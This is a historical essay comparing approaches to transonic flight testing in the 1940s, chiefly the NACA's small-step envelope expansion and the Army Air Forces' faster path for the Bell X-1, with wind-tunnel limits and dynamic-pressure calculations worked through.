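# Small-step flight testing near the speed of sound: the Bell X-1, the Miles M.52 and the de Havilland DH 108

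## Flying near the speed of sound in the 1940s

The American Bell X-1 and the British Miles M.52 and de Havilland DH 108 were experimental aircraft of the mid-1940s. Bell and Miles designed theirs to fly faster than sound. De Havilland built the DH 108 to study swept wings on an aircraft without a horizontal tail, then tested it at speeds approaching that of sound. An aircraft's Mach number is its speed divided by the local speed of sound, so Mach 1 is the speed of sound. The X-1, then called the XS-1, passed Mach 1 in October 1947. The British government cancelled the M.52 before it flew, and a DH 108 broke up in the air in September 1946, killing its pilot.

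Engineers on all three projects faced the question of how much faster each test flight should be than the last, and how much they should learn in between. The question was hard because nobody could properly reproduce speeds near that of sound on the ground. Small-step testing means raising the speed a little at a time and studying the measurements before going further.

### The organisations and the dates

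Two American organizations shared the X-1, and their relations were sometimes strained. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the forerunner of NASA, was the government's civilian agency for flight research, and its Langley laboratory in Virginia ran large wind tunnels. It had neither the money nor the authority to buy a research aircraft (Young 1997, *Meeting the Challenge of Supersonic Flight*). The Army Air Forces, which became the US Air Force in September 1947, had both, and ordered the X-1 from Bell Aircraft, the New York State company that had built America's first jet. German and British jets had taken the United States by surprise during the war, and senior Army airmen partly blamed the NACA. *The Transonic Wind Tunnel and the NACA Technical Culture* (Corneliussen) describes how the two organizations also competed after the war for control of the next generation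 of wind tunnels.

By 1946 the Ministry of Supply ran government aircraft research and purchasing in Britain. Miles Aircraft, a fairly small firm best known for training and light aircraft, designed the M.52. De Havilland, maker of the wartime Mosquito, was much larger.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 1943 | An Army general asks the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán whether anyone could build an aircraft for Mach 1.5; a few days later he answers yes |
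| Autumn 1943 | The British government commissions the M.52, with a target speed of 1,000 mph |
| March 1944 | The NACA, the Army Air Forces and the US Navy agree at Langley that they need a research aircraft, but not on how fast it should go |
| March 1945 | Bell receives the contract for three X-1s |
| January–March 1946 | The X-1 makes ten unpowered glides in Florida |
| February 1946 | The British government cancels the M.52 |
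| May 1946 | The DH 108 first flies |
| September 1946 | A DH 108 breaks up near Mach 0.875 |
| October–December 1946 | X-1 flights resume at Muroc, a dry lake bed in California, first as glides and then under rocket power |
| October 1947 | The X-1 reaches Mach 1.06 |
| May 1948 | Five pilots have now flown an X-1 past Mach 1, for a total of about 16 minutes |

### The air over a wing and a tail

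The speed of sound depends on temperature. Anderson's *Research in Supersonic Flight and the Breaking of the Sound Barrier* gives it as 1,117 feet per second at sea level, or about 760 mph. It is closer to 660 mph in the cold air at 43,000 feet, so the X-1 reached Mach 1.06 there at 700 mph.

Air speeds up as it passes over the curved top of a wing, so some of the air around an aircraft can be moving faster than sound while the aircraft itself is flying well below Mach 1. In the transonic range, roughly Mach 0.7 to 1.3, the flow around the aircraft is partly subsonic and partly supersonic. Von Kármán and the physicist Hugh Dryden coined the word "transonic". Each wing has a critical Mach number, the flight speed at which the air first reaches Mach 1 somewhere on its surface. A thin wing disturbs the air less than a thick one, so its critical Mach number is higher.

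Past that point, a pocket of supersonic air grows over the wing and ends in a shock wave, a layer thinner than a sheet of paper across which pressure and temperature rise sharply. The air behind a strong shock may separate from the surface. Drag then rises, lift falls, and the disturbed air shakes the wing or the tail behind it. Pilots feel this as buffeting.

The tail matters as much as the wing. On a conventional aircraft, it includes a small horizontal wing at the rear of the fuselage, with enough leverage to tip the whole aircraft. The front part is the stabilizer, which did not move in flight on most aircraft of the period. The hinged rear part is the elevator. When the pilot pulls back on the control column, the elevator's rear edge rises, the air pushes the tail down, and the nose comes up.

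In steady flight the forces on the wing and tail balance, and the pilot barely has to push or pull on the controls. A trim change upsets that balance. When a shock wave moves along the wing, for example, the lift shifts, and the nose rises or falls unless the pilot corrects it. The pilot normally does this with the elevator, but a shock wave on the tail can make the elevator nearly useless. At low speed, moving the elevator changes the pressure over the whole tail, including the part in front of the hinge. Pressure changes cannot travel forward through supersonic air, so with a shock wave on the tail, the front part stops responding.

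In November 1941 the Lockheed test pilot Ralph Virden lost elevator control while diving a P-38 fighter, and the disturbed air from the wings tore off the tail. Other wartime pilots found their controls frozen or reversed in high-speed dives.

Designers had several remedies in mind by 1944. For the X-1, the NACA asked for a tail thinner than the wing, so that shock waves would not form on both at the same speed. It also asked for a stabilizer that the pilot could tilt in flight, with a separate elevator behind it. Miles gave the M.52 an all-moving tail, a single pivoting surface that served as the pilot's main control for raising and lowering the nose.

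Whether an aircraft that misbehaves also breaks depends heavily on dynamic pressure, the quantity that sets the size of the air loads. Its usual form is half the air density times the speed squared. The speed of sound depends in turn on the ratio of air pressure to density, and substituting that relation gives a form better suited to fast flight:

Dynamic pressure = 0.7 × air pressure × (Mach number)²

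At a given Mach number, dynamic pressure depends on the pressure of the undisturbed air around the aircraft, which falls steeply with height. At Mach 0.9 the dynamic pressure is about 1,200 pounds per square foot at sea level and about 220 at 40,000 feet. Shock waves appear at about the same Mach number at both heights, so the pilot faces similar problems, but the same lurch of the nose puts more than five times as much load on the structure at sea level. An aircraft that survives a loss of control at high altitude might therefore break up at the same Mach number near the ground.

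One argument for a rocket aircraft was that it could collect data in level flight rather than in a dive. Young describes an Army design study, finished in April 1944, which estimated that a rocket would allow level runs of up to two minutes at high altitude. A dive into the dense lower air gave at most 20 to 30 seconds of useful data, under much heavier loads.

### The gap in the wind tunnels

A wind tunnel blows air past a stationary model, usually in the narrowest part of the duct, the throat. Air in a throat can't go faster than Mach 1. A model narrows the passage further, so the air squeezing past it reaches Mach 1 while the air approaching it is still slower. More fan power then doesn't raise the test speed, a limit engineers called choking. Shock waves also caused trouble by spreading from the model to the tunnel walls and bouncing back. According to Becker's *The High-Speed Frontier*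 (1980), conventional tunnels seemed useless between about Mach 0.8 and 1.2.

Becker, who ran Langley's 16-foot high-speed tunnel, recalls a colleague's finding that the choking speed depended almost entirely on how much of the throat the model blocked. For ordinary air, the largest share of the throat's area that a model can block before the tunnel chokes at Mach number M is:

Blocked share = 1 − 1.728M ÷ (1 + 0.2M²)³

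That comes to 3.7 percent at Mach 0.8, 0.9 percent at Mach 0.9 and 0.2 percent at Mach 0.95, so each small increase in speed required a much smaller model.

Langley nevertheless built small models, mounted them on supports that did not add to the blockage, and more than doubled the power of its 8-foot tunnel, which restarted in February 1945. Becker reports tests of an X-1 model there to about Mach 0.92 before the aircraft's first high-speed flights. Young gives similar figures, with reliable data to about Mach 0.9 and reasonably confident predictions to Mach 0.93. Anderson ends the tunnel data at Mach 0.85, but Becker's higher figure is probably more accurate because he was at Langley at the time.

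Small models could not fully reproduce the airflow over an aircraft, because the behaviour of air close to a surface depends on the Reynolds number, which compares the effects of size and speed with the air's viscosity. In the tunnel, this number was about one-fifth of its value for the small research aircraft. A tunnel with slots in its walls was a better solution. A 12-inch pilot version first ran early in 1947, but the large slotted tunnels came only after the X-1 had passed Mach 1.

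In the meantime engineers used makeshifts:

- **Falling bodies.** Aircraft released instrumented shapes from high altitude, and engineers measured their drag as they fell, at speeds up to about Mach 1.3. The figures were good enough for estimating how much thrust a research aircraft would need. They said little about lift or control.
- **Rocket models.** Rockets carried models through the whole transonic range and beyond, and the measurements grew more varied and more accurate as the method matured. Every firing cost a model, often with complex instruments inside it. Langley's rocket group used up 386 of them from 1947 to 1949.
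- **Wing-flow tests.** Robert Gilruth of Langley proposed mounting a tiny model on top of a fighter's wing. When the fighter dived, the air over the wing ran faster than the aircraft itself, so the model experienced speeds up to about Mach 1.3. This produced the first continuous curves of lift, drag and turning moment through Mach 1. The flow was uneven, however, and the wing's own shock wave could pass across the model.

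Becker and his tunnel colleagues at first thought little of the wing-flow idea. Gilruth replied that any transonic data would be better than none, and his results impressed them. But by mid-1946 results differed from method to method, and companies using the data had begun to ask why. A Langley group explained some of the differences in straight-wing drag by Reynolds number. For complete aircraft shapes, it found very large discrepancies that it could not explain, although the broad trends were similar. In June 1947 the group reported no new conclusions, and by then even the trends disagreed in some cases.

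Becker later argued that the original reason for building research aircraft no longer applied by the time they flew at transonic speeds, because engineers had already found ways around choking in wind tunnels. He thought a main value of the flights was to check the ground methods. His argument is reasonable for the pressures on a wing at high subsonic speed. It is weaker for control, because several sets of data give limited help to a pilot about to fly at Mach 0.95 if nobody can say which set is right.

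### Expanding a flight envelope

An aircraft's flight envelope is the combinations of speed, altitude and load at which its engineers know it flies safely. They measure load in g, multiples of the aircraft's weight. The Army Air Forces and the NACA insisted that the X-1 withstand 18 g, about 50 percent more than any existing fighter. Benson Hamlin, one of Bell's designers, called this an "ignorance factor". The extra strength gave some protection against unknown dangers, but engineers still did not know where those dangers were.

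Envelope expansion means enlarging an aircraft's envelope through a series of test flights, each going somewhat beyond the last. The increment is the planned increase in Mach number from one test point to the next. NASA (2026) still uses the term for flying its X-59, a quiet supersonic research aircraft, faster and higher while validating safety and performance. The pilot flies set manoeuvres, including a "rollercoaster" sequence of pitching the nose, and NASA engineers examine the structure's motion, the loads and the flight controls. A flight that reaches a new speed without yielding such information expands the envelope only in a limited sense.

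Near the speed of sound, even the airspeed reading could be wrong. An airspeed instrument compares the pressure of air brought to rest in a tube with the pressure of the surrounding air, and near Mach 1 the aircraft's own shock waves disturb the second measurement. Papers from a conference at Muroc, published by the NACA (1948), describe an error in the X-1's wing-mounted system that grew to about 8 percent of the pressure difference just above Mach 1, then dropped abruptly as a shock wave passed over the measuring holes. Without correction, an error of that size would make an instrument show roughly Mach 0.94 at a true Mach 1.0. Engineers therefore distinguished the indicated Mach number, which the pilot saw, from the corrected one, which they calculated afterwards. When pilots increased speed in steps of a few hundredths of a Mach number, the difference between the two could be larger than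 the step.

A record attempt has a narrower purpose than a research flight, because its success is measured only by speed. In August 1947 the US Marine pilot Marion Carl set a world speed record of 650.796 mph in the Douglas D-558-I Skystreak, a jet that the NACA had wanted for slower and longer research flights. Geoffrey de Havilland was practising for a record attempt when his DH 108 broke up.

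An acceptance test, by contrast, shows a customer that a manufacturer has met its contract. Bell had to demonstrate 2.5 minutes of flight at full thrust, satisfactory control up to Mach 0.8, and a structure that withstood 8 g both at minimum speed and at no more than 500 mph. The company was willing to rely on its pilot's judgment of how the aircraft handled. The contract did not require it to measure how the loads built up on the way to Mach 0.8, or to test the aircraft beyond that speed.

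## The NACA's case for small steps with complete data at each

Engineers at Langley objected that Bell's contract required too little testing. In September 1946, the day before the DH 108 broke up, Henry Reid, who ran the laboratory, wrote to NACA headquarters that taking the X-1 to Mach 0.8 and pulling 8 g was poor preparation for research flying. He wanted a systematic study of the aircraft's stability, control and structural loads at successive speeds up to Mach 0.8. He considered faster flight extremely hazardous and did not want to ask any pilot to attempt it until the NACA knew that the aircraft behaved well in every respect below Mach 0.8.

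A month earlier, Bell's project engineer had told the Army that the company saw no need to delay a flight to analyse data from the last one, or because a recording instrument had failed. Reid argued that in that case Langley's pilots should not do the research flying, and the Army should pay Bell to do it under NACA supervision. Headquarters refused. According to Young, the proposal was bad politics while the NACA was asking Congress for a new supersonic research centre. It was also awkward, because a Bell pilot would have flown the same aircraft to the same speeds after the same limited tests.

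The Army and the NACA eventually agreed that Bell would make about 20 flights. Bell's pilot, Chalmers Goodlin, flew most of the test points the NACA wanted, and Bell had made 22 powered flights by June 1947. The NACA's engineers had less data than they had hoped, but they thought it was enough to begin their own programme.

### Williams's plan

Walter Williams, a stability and control specialist in his late twenties, led the NACA's X-1 team. He wrote the programme's plan in June 1946, before the X-1's first powered flight, and divided it into two phases.

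In the first phase, NACA pilots would find what Williams called the "operational limits of the airplane". They would raise the Mach number in definite increments, "such as 0.83, 0.86, 0.89", and collect complete data on stability and control at each speed. They would also use strain gauges, which measure how far metal stretches under load, to collect enough data to make engineers confident about the air loads. In the second phase, they would use manometers, which record air pressure, to map the loads in detail across the wing and tail.

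Williams estimated that the first phase would take eight successful flights at each speed, and possibly 48 in all. If Bell changed the aircraft's configuration, the pilots would probably have to repeat the whole series, including tests below Mach 0.8. If they met control difficulties, they would stop to investigate, which would add more flights.

Forty-eight flights at eight per speed make six steps. Williams named only three speeds, and only as examples, but if he meant to keep the same interval, the sixth step would end just short of the speed of sound:

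0.80 + (6 × 0.03) = Mach 0.98

This endpoint is an inference, but it fits the rest of the plan, in which Williams never mentioned trying to exceed Mach 1. A seventh step would have reached Mach 1.01 and brought the total to 56 successful flights.

Young defines a successful flight as one on which every aircraft system and all the equipment for recording and transmitting data work, and the pilot flies the planned profile precisely. He puts the historical odds of that at about even, so 48 successes would have required roughly 100 missions. The definition and the odds are Young's, not Williams's.

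Young thinks such a programme might have lasted a year or more, but the pace of later flying suggests that this estimate is too low. Each of the two X-1s made 15 flights between early January and mid-May 1948, or about three and a half a month. At that rate, one aircraft would have needed 14 months for 48 flights and more than two years for 96.

### What the NACA wanted to know at each speed

An aircraft is stable if it tends to return to steady flight after a disturbance. Engineers can measure this by recording how far the pilot has to move the controls, how hard he has to push or pull, and how the aircraft responds. They may see a problem in the record before the pilot feels it. For example, if the elevator has to move further at each new speed to produce the same response, it is losing its effect.

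Complete data at each speed required more than one steady run. In *Toward Mach 2* (Hunley, 1999), the historian Richard Hallion describes how the NACA later tested the Skystreak. Pilots used abrupt pull-ups to study stability in pitch and abrupt rolls to study stability from side to side. They also briefly pulsed the elevator and rudder to study how the aircraft's motion developed after a disturbance.

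On the X-1 even one such manoeuvre could use up a flight. In the NACA papers from the 1948 conference at Muroc, Williams explained that the engine ran for only about two minutes at full thrust. Above about Mach 0.90 the pilot had time to climb, accelerate and perform a single manoeuvre, and any further data came on a "catch as catch can" basis. As the tanks emptied, the aircraft also lost more than 40 percent of its weight, from just over 12,000 pounds to about 7,000, and its centre of gravity moved. Engineers therefore had trouble comparing measurements taken at the same Mach number but with different amounts of fuel. These limits largely explain why Williams allowed eight flights for each speed.

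When Reid sent the plan to headquarters, he warned that progress would depend on "estimates which may be off several hundred percent". He may have meant the predicted loads and handling, the number of flights, or both. The warning is a strong argument for small steps, at least where loads are concerned. The X-1 was about 50 percent stronger than a fighter, but that margin would be little help if the true load were several times the estimate.

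A small step reduces the effect of a wrong prediction, because engineers have to predict only the change in load since the last measurement. To take invented figures, suppose engineers use wind-tunnel data to predict a tail load of 1,000 pounds at Mach 0.95, and the true load is 300 percent higher, or 4,000 pounds. Now suppose they have already measured 1,000 pounds in flight at Mach 0.92, and predict a rise of 200 pounds by Mach 0.95. If the true rise is also 300 percent higher than predicted, it is 800 pounds, and the total load is 1,800 pounds.

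This protection is weaker where loads or handling change abruptly within a step. In later Skystreak flights, for example, the push the pilot needed to keep the aircraft in balance rose from about 5 pounds at Mach 0.82 to about 30 at Mach 0.87, depending on the stabilizer setting, according to Hallion's account in Hunley. A pilot moving up by Mach 0.03 at a time would have met that change over about two steps, with a chance to stop after the first, instead of all at once in a single step from Mach 0.82 to 0.87.

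Hartley Soulé, who managed the research aircraft programme at Langley, put the case to Army officers in the summer of 1947. Bell's flights had shown no important shock-wave effects up to Mach 0.82, but Soulé expected large changes in stability, control and vibration above Mach 0.85, based on flight and wind-tunnel data. The NACA therefore planned to "increase speed cautiously in small increments" and to explore each one thoroughly before going faster.

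The NACA was less cautious about altitude than about speed. It intended to fly at 30,000 feet, while Soulé expected the Army to fly at 50,000 to 60,000 feet. By his figures, the dynamic pressure at Mach 0.8 was about 250 pounds per square foot at 30,000 feet, nearly four times the 65 or so at 60,000. He conceded that losing control at the greater height would probably not break the aircraft. His colleagues had other worries about flying so high, including high-speed stalls and the danger to the pilot if the cockpit lost pressure. Soulé also warned against long glides into denser air.

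### The aircraft the NACA preferred

Many of the X-1's limits came from its rocket engine, which the NACA had opposed from the start. John Stack, who led Langley's research on high-speed airflow, told the Army in 1944 that a couple of minutes of power per flight could not yield the kind or amount of data researchers needed. He also argued that results from a jet would apply more directly to the next generation of aircraft. Langley's chief test pilot, Melvin Gough, privately called the rocket engine "a damned firecracker" and said no NACA pilot would ever be allowed to fly a rocket-powered aircraft.

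After losing the argument with the Army, Stack turned to the Navy and told its officials that the Army's aircraft probably would not survive many flights. The Navy then ordered the jet that became the Douglas D-558-I Skystreak, with a maximum speed of no more than Mach 1. Douglas built it to the same 18 g strength as the X-1 and, on the NACA's advice, also gave it an adjustable stabilizer. It carried 634 pounds of instruments and had 400 pressure-measuring holes in its wing, compared with 240 in the X-1's.

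| | Skystreak | X-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Engine | Turbojet | Rocket |
| Contract | $6.89 million for six aircraft | $4.28 million for three aircraft |
| Average price | $1.15 million | $1.43 million |
| First flight by a NACA pilot | November 1947 | October 1947 |

The average for the Skystreak is approximate, because Douglas built only three. The Navy used the rest of the order for a faster, swept-wing successor, the D-558-II Skyrocket.

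The Skystreak provided the long programme of measurements that Stack had wanted. NASA's *D-558-I Skystreak* reports 229 flights by the three aircraft between 1947 and 1953, including 101 in Douglas's own programme on the first aircraft. The NACA gathered data on handling, tail loads, buffeting and the pressures over the wing. Its pilots found that a wing tended to drop above about Mach 0.84. Engineers improved the airflow by adding vortex generators, small devices that stir the air close to the wing's surface. Boeing later used them on its B-47 and B-52 bombers and its 707 airliner.

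Much of this came late. The NACA's first Skystreak flight came about six weeks after the X-1 had passed Mach 1, and its main studies of stability ran from 1950 to 1953, by which time the large slotted wind tunnels had begun to work. Young considers the Skystreak unnecessary in hindsight, because new fighters would soon outperform it and could have collected transonic data at much less cost. NASA counts it among the few sources of such data between 1947 and 1950, and adds that engineers used its results to check the new tunnels. Young's argument is strong on speed, since the Skystreak passed Mach 1 only once, in a dive, but less convincing on measurement, because an ordinary fighter had neither the Skystreak's strength nor its hundreds of pressure holes.

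Howard Lilly became the first NACA test pilot to die in the line of duty on 3 May 1948, when the second Skystreak crashed after taking off from Muroc. Four days earlier he had flown it to Mach 0.88, its highest Mach number up to then. According to NASA's *Howard C. Lilly*, a part failed in the engine's compressor as he climbed away. Fragments cut through the engine casing and the fuselage, severing the main fuel lines and the control cables. The aircraft rolled, dived into the lake bed and exploded.

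The crash happened just after take-off and had nothing to do with the speed of sound, and smaller speed increments would not have prevented it. Douglas fitted the third aircraft with duplicate control cables, armour around the emergency fuel pump and fuel lines, and stronger hoses. The NACA did not fly the Skystreak again until April 1949.

Lilly's death illustrates a drawback of the NACA's method. Every extra flight is another chance for an engine, a valve or a landing gear to fail. One fatal crash in 229 flights is too little evidence for a reliable rate, and the X-1 was a very different aircraft. But if each flight carried a 1-in-229 risk of a fatal crash, a programme of 100 flights would have about a 35 percent chance of at least one, and a programme of ten about 4 percent. Small steps reduce the danger from the unknown at each new speed, but they make a pilot safer overall only if that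 reduction is larger than the ordinary risk added by the extra flights.

### The charge of defeatism

The Army officers in charge of the X-1 wanted a faster programme, and some of the sharpest criticism of the NACA reached them through Robert Stanley, Bell's chief engineer. In March 1947 Stanley reported on a meeting at which Soulé had shown no interest in the third X-1, whose planned fuel pump was expected to give it a much higher top speed. Stanley called this a "defeatist attitude" towards reaching the speed of sound. He suspected that the NACA was filling time until the Skystreak arrived. He also predicted that the NACA would fly the X-1 at low altitude until the aircraft met buffeting or a trim change and then stop, which it could do just as well with an ordinary jet fighter.

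In his report, Stanley also quoted an Army colonel, Osmond Ritland, as saying that the NACA would do a thorough job, "but they will take forever". Stanley wanted the Army to pay Bell for the high-speed flights, so he had a reason to make the NACA look slow, and he admitted that his view might be extreme. Still, Ritland and his superior had formed similar doubts in their own meetings with the NACA. Decades later, Ritland maintained that Soulé had refused to believe the X-1 could go supersonic. Young thinks this is unfair, because Soulé's doubts seem to have been mainly about trying it below 60,000 feet.

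One of the NACA's two answers came from Soulé, who argued that a slower, more systematic programme was the better way to obtain "basic knowledge and design data". Fighter designers needed to know how loads and control forces changed throughout the transonic range, and a single flight past Mach 1 could not provide that. The argument is persuasive about what designers needed, but it does not explain why they should wait a year or more to learn whether supersonic flight was possible.

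Williams answered the charge of slowness after hearing in April 1947 that Bell might need 50 or 60 flights to reach Mach 1. If so, he wrote, Bell's programme was unnecessary, because the NACA could settle the matter in "fifty flights or so" by following his original plan. His estimate is close to the 56 successful flights that a seventh step would have required, but it makes no allowance for failed flights.

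The NACA pilot Herbert Hoover flew an X-1 past Mach 1 on 10 March 1948, less than five months after the NACA's first flight in the aircraft. But the Air Force pilot Charles Yeager had already shown that an X-1 could survive the attempt, so Hoover's flight is weak evidence of how long the NACA would have taken on its own.

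## The Army Air Forces' case for fewer and faster steps

The Army officers behind the X-1 thought delay was dangerous. Jet fighters were getting faster every year, and ordinary service pilots would soon be flying them close to the speed of sound, whether or not anyone had finished measuring what happened at those speeds. In December 1943 Robert Wolf, an engineer at Bell, warned the NACA that jets would run into the same trouble in level flight that propeller fighters met in full-power dives. By late 1945 manufacturers had offered the Army designs for rocket-boosted interceptors that would exceed 700 mph, and by mid-1947 the swept-wing XF-86 fighter was close to its first flight. The Army had good reason to want a test pilot in a very strong aircraft over an empty desert to meet the unknown dangers before a young officer in a squadron fighter did.

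The dates lend this argument some support. Young puts the XF-86's first dive past Mach 1 in March 1948, about five months after the X-1's flight. If the NACA had started its own programme in July 1947 and flown as often as each X-1 did early the next year, it would have needed until about November 1948 to finish the 56 flights that Williams's increments implied, even if none of them failed. The XF-86 would therefore have passed Mach 1 first. The argument is weaker on what the fighter's designers could learn from the X-1, because the XF-86 had swept wings and the X-1 had straight ones.

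The Army also had a narrower question than the NACA. It wanted to know whether a pilot could take an aircraft past Mach 1 and keep control of it, and a single successful flight would show that he could.

### Kotcher's argument for a rocket

Before the war, Ezra Kotcher taught engineering at Wright Field in Ohio, the Army's centre for aircraft development. In August 1939 he recommended a programme of research flights near the speed of sound. He thought propeller aircraft could never fly fast enough for the work, so the research aircraft would need gas turbines or rockets. The Army was preparing for war and set the idea aside.

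By 1944 Kotcher was in uniform and in charge of the project. He commissioned the study that compared a jet with a rocket, and jokingly titled it "Mach 0.999" so that senior officers in Washington would not be alarmed by the thought of Mach 1. The jet that the NACA proposed that July would typically have made its fast runs at Mach 0.85. *Ezra Kotcher and the Configuration Aerodynamics of the Bell X-1 and X-2* (Takahashi, 2024) points out that Kotcher was also working on the Army's first jet fighters. He therefore knew that the kind of research jet the NACA proposed would be hardly faster than the fighters it was meant to help.

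Bell's calculations supported him. With the most powerful jet engine then expected, the aircraft would have reached only about Mach 0.9 at sea level, and less at altitude. Carrying both a jet for the climb and a rocket for the fast run would have made the aircraft too large. An aircraft with only a rocket would burn fuel quickly, but it would climb at more than 20,000 feet a minute, so the climb would use less fuel than one might expect.

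Kotcher also had a scientific reason for preferring a rocket. Engineers can work out an aircraft's drag in flight only if they know its thrust, and in March 1944 he wrote that nobody had yet managed to measure the net thrust of a jet engine in the air. They could measure a rocket's thrust directly with a simple mount, and a rocket needed no air intake to complicate the flow. This partly answered the NACA's complaint that a rocket would produce too little data, although the runs would still be short.

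In 1960 Emerson Conlon, who had handled the Skystreak for the Navy, wrote to Kotcher that he had once been sure the more conservative approach would prove better, but that "experience proved that your approach was the right one". The letter is some evidence for Kotcher's approach, since Conlon had no reason to flatter a former rival, but he was judging a risky choice after it had succeeded.

### Strength, launch and landing

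Kotcher wrote in the same 1944 memorandum that the aircraft would have "excess strength" for safety, since it had no bombs or guns to carry. The 18 g that the Army and the NACA settled on was an ultimate load, the load at which the structure might fail. Takahashi divides it by the usual safety factor of 1.5 to get 12 g, the load the aircraft should bear without damage.

In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Supersonic Research Airplane XS-1* (1948), Robert Stanley and his Bell colleague Roy Sandstrom explained that the aircraft was designed to withstand 18 g because they could not predict how the air loads would spread over it or how hard it would shake. The wing was only 8 percent as thick as it was wide from front to back, so Bell made it strong enough with an aluminium skin more than half an inch thick near the fuselage. Accounts differ on how willingly Bell adopted the 18 g figure. In his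 foreword to the NACA conference papers, Hunley writes that the company had arrived at it independently, but Benson Hamlin recalled protesting against it in vain.

The figure also needs a qualification. Bell calculated it for an aircraft weighing 8,410 pounds, with most of its fuel gone. At the launch weight of 13,034 pounds, the same total force on the wing would amount to:

18 × 8,410 ÷ 13,034 = 11.6 g

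The pilot therefore had his full margin only late in a flight. That suited a research aircraft fairly well, because he burned much of the fuel before reaching his highest speed.

Other choices limited how many new things could go wrong at once. Kotcher and the NACA rejected swept wings because no American had test data on them. Bell modelled the fuselage on a .50-calibre bullet, a shape known to be stable at supersonic speed. It chose a rocket engine that burned alcohol with liquid oxygen over one that used nitric acid and aniline, which ignite on contact with each other. The pilot could light or shut down each of the engine's four chambers separately. He could not adjust the thrust of any one chamber, but he could cut all power at once.

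The engineers disagreed about how to launch the X-1. The NACA wanted it to take off from a runway, partly to collect data on ordinary flying. It also suspected that dropping the aircraft from a bomber would rule out testing at Langley, which lay next to populated areas, and so weaken its control of the programme. Stanley and Hamlin wanted to drop it from a B-29. The dispute was settled after the fuel pump fell behind schedule and Bell replaced it with a system that forced the fuel out with high-pressure nitrogen. The heavy tanks this required cut the fuel load from 8,160 pounds to about 4,680 and the time at full thrust from 4.2 minutes to 2.5, so the aircraft no longer had fuel to spare for a take-off.

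An air launch was safer than a runway takeoff if the engine failed. Just after leaving a runway, a heavy aircraft full of rocket fuel would have had no good options, whereas a pilot at 25,000 feet could dump the fuel and glide home. Stanley and Sandstrom added that he could bail out, but when Yeager asked Richard Frost, Bell's project engineer, about bailing out, Frost told him he would have no chance of surviving.

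Bell tested the drop in small steps. Its engineers first used the pressure holes in the X-1's wing to check that the air would push the two aircraft apart. They then raised the bomber's speed from one drop to the next, with fresh red paint smeared on the guide rails so that any contact would leave a mark. They found no marks. But carrying a rocket aircraft under a bomber was still hazardous. In December 1946 a valve failed during the climb and the pilot could not empty the oxygen tank. The B-29 had to land with the loaded X-1 still attached, less than a foot above the runway, and with a nose wheel that would not stay up.

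Kotcher had suggested Muroc in December 1944. The dry lake covered 44 square miles, and Yeager later reported that the X-1 needed 10,000 to 12,000 feet to stop without brakes. The first glides took place in Florida because winter rain was likely to flood the lake. On one glide the pilot came down 400 feet short of the runway, and on two others part of the landing gear folded up. When the brakes failed on the first landing at Muroc, the X-1 rolled out onto the lake bed.

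### The contest over who should fly

Colonel George Smith, who ran experimental aircraft projects at Wright Field, had trouble deciding who should fly the X-1 at high speed. In 1945 he intended to hire Bell to do it. In April 1946 he told the NACA that its pilots would do the work, but that they would have to fly "beyond the range of safety" or give the aircraft back. That October the Army Air Forces and the NACA agreed that it would be fairest to hire a pilot for such dangerous flying, then found that neither had the money. In February 1947 they gave the job to the NACA again.

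In September 1946, Stanley and Chalmers Goodlin had shaken hands on a deal that would give Goodlin $150,000 over five years for taking the X-1 through Mach 1. The Army's whole X-1 budget for the 1948 fiscal year was $192,000.

In March 1947 Stanley proposed that Bell fly one X-1 quickly to "run interference" for the NACA, which would follow with its detailed research. He told George Lewis, the NACA's director of research, that this would take only a few flights, and Lewis agreed. In its formal proposal, however, Bell asked the Army to pay its costs plus a fee, and guaranteed neither a result nor a finishing date. Frost told Williams unofficially to expect 30 to 60 weeks of flying. Bell had accused the NACA of dawdling, but its own programme would have taken about as long as the one Williams had planned.

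Smith thought the price exorbitant, and Goodlin's bonus outraged him. He offered Bell a fixed-price contract that he was fairly sure it could not accept, and on 1 May he reported that Bell had refused. By then his deputy, Osmond Ritland, had suggested using the Army's own Flight Test Division under Colonel Albert Boyd. This broke with custom, because Army pilots had done little more than spot-check manufacturers' results since 1926, although the division had acquired a research branch and a test pilots' school in 1944. Boyd replied "You bet!" when Smith asked whether his people could do it.

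Boyd wanted to prove that military pilots could do research flying, so he had as much interest in speed as Stanley did. Larry Bell, the company's president, appealed over Smith's head, and the case went to General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the Army Air Forces. Spaatz considered it for more than three weeks. On 24 June 1947 his headquarters gave the programme to Boyd's division.

Boyd knew the risk, and later said an accident could have set the supersonic programme back by a couple of years. He and his deputy went through all 125 pilots in the division, looking for precise flying and steadiness under pressure, and chose Yeager. They picked Jack Ridley, a test pilot with a master's degree in aeronautical engineering, as project engineer.

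### The draft plan of April 1947

Army engineers had drawn up a tentative programme in April, based largely on Bell's proposal. They expected it to take about 30 flights and nine months:

1. About five flights, up to Mach 0.8, to get used to the aircraft.
2. Several flights to study its handling up to about Mach 0.87.
3. A series of steep climbs to greater and greater heights, perhaps as far as 100,000 feet, reaching up to Mach 1.1 on the way.
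4. Level runs at about 70,000 feet, possibly at 800 mph, and then at 60,000, 50,000, 40,000 and 30,000 feet.
5. Several take-offs from the ground, and perhaps an altitude record.

To save time, the aircraft would carry few instruments, but the engineers wanted recorders with "some chance of remaining intact if the aircraft is destroyed".

The fourth stage of the Army's draft would have increased the air load in steps. If the X-1 had reached 800 mph at every height, the dynamic pressure would have been roughly 95 pounds per square foot at 70,000 feet, then 155, 250, 400 and finally 610 at 30,000 feet. The pilot would have first flown at supersonic speed in very thin air, then come down into heavier loads, each about one and a half times the last. Williams, by contrast, proposed to hold the height and raise the speed a little at a time.

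### What altitude protects against

The formula for dynamic pressure explains the gap between Soulé's two figures for Mach 0.8, about 250 pounds per square foot at 30,000 feet and 65 at 60,000. The Mach number is the same in both cases, so only the air pressure differs. In a standard atmosphere it is about 628 pounds per square foot at 30,000 feet and 150 at 60,000:

- At 30,000 feet: 0.7 × 628 × 0.8² = 281
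- At 60,000 feet: 0.7 × 150 × 0.8² = 67

Soulé's lower figure for 30,000 feet came from actual flights and would be correct for nearly 33,000 feet. With either figure, the load falls by about three-quarters.

A wing's lift is the dynamic pressure times its area times a lift coefficient, which depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. The X-1's wing had an area of 130 square feet. Assuming a maximum coefficient of 1 for a rough estimate, the wing could produce at most 32,500 pounds of lift at Mach 0.8 at Soulé's lower height, and 8,450 pounds at 60,000 feet. For an aircraft of 8,410 pounds, that is about 4 g and 1 g. No matter how violently the nose pitched at 60,000 feet, the wing could not produce anything near the 18 g needed to break it, though shaking or an uneven load on the tail might still do damage.

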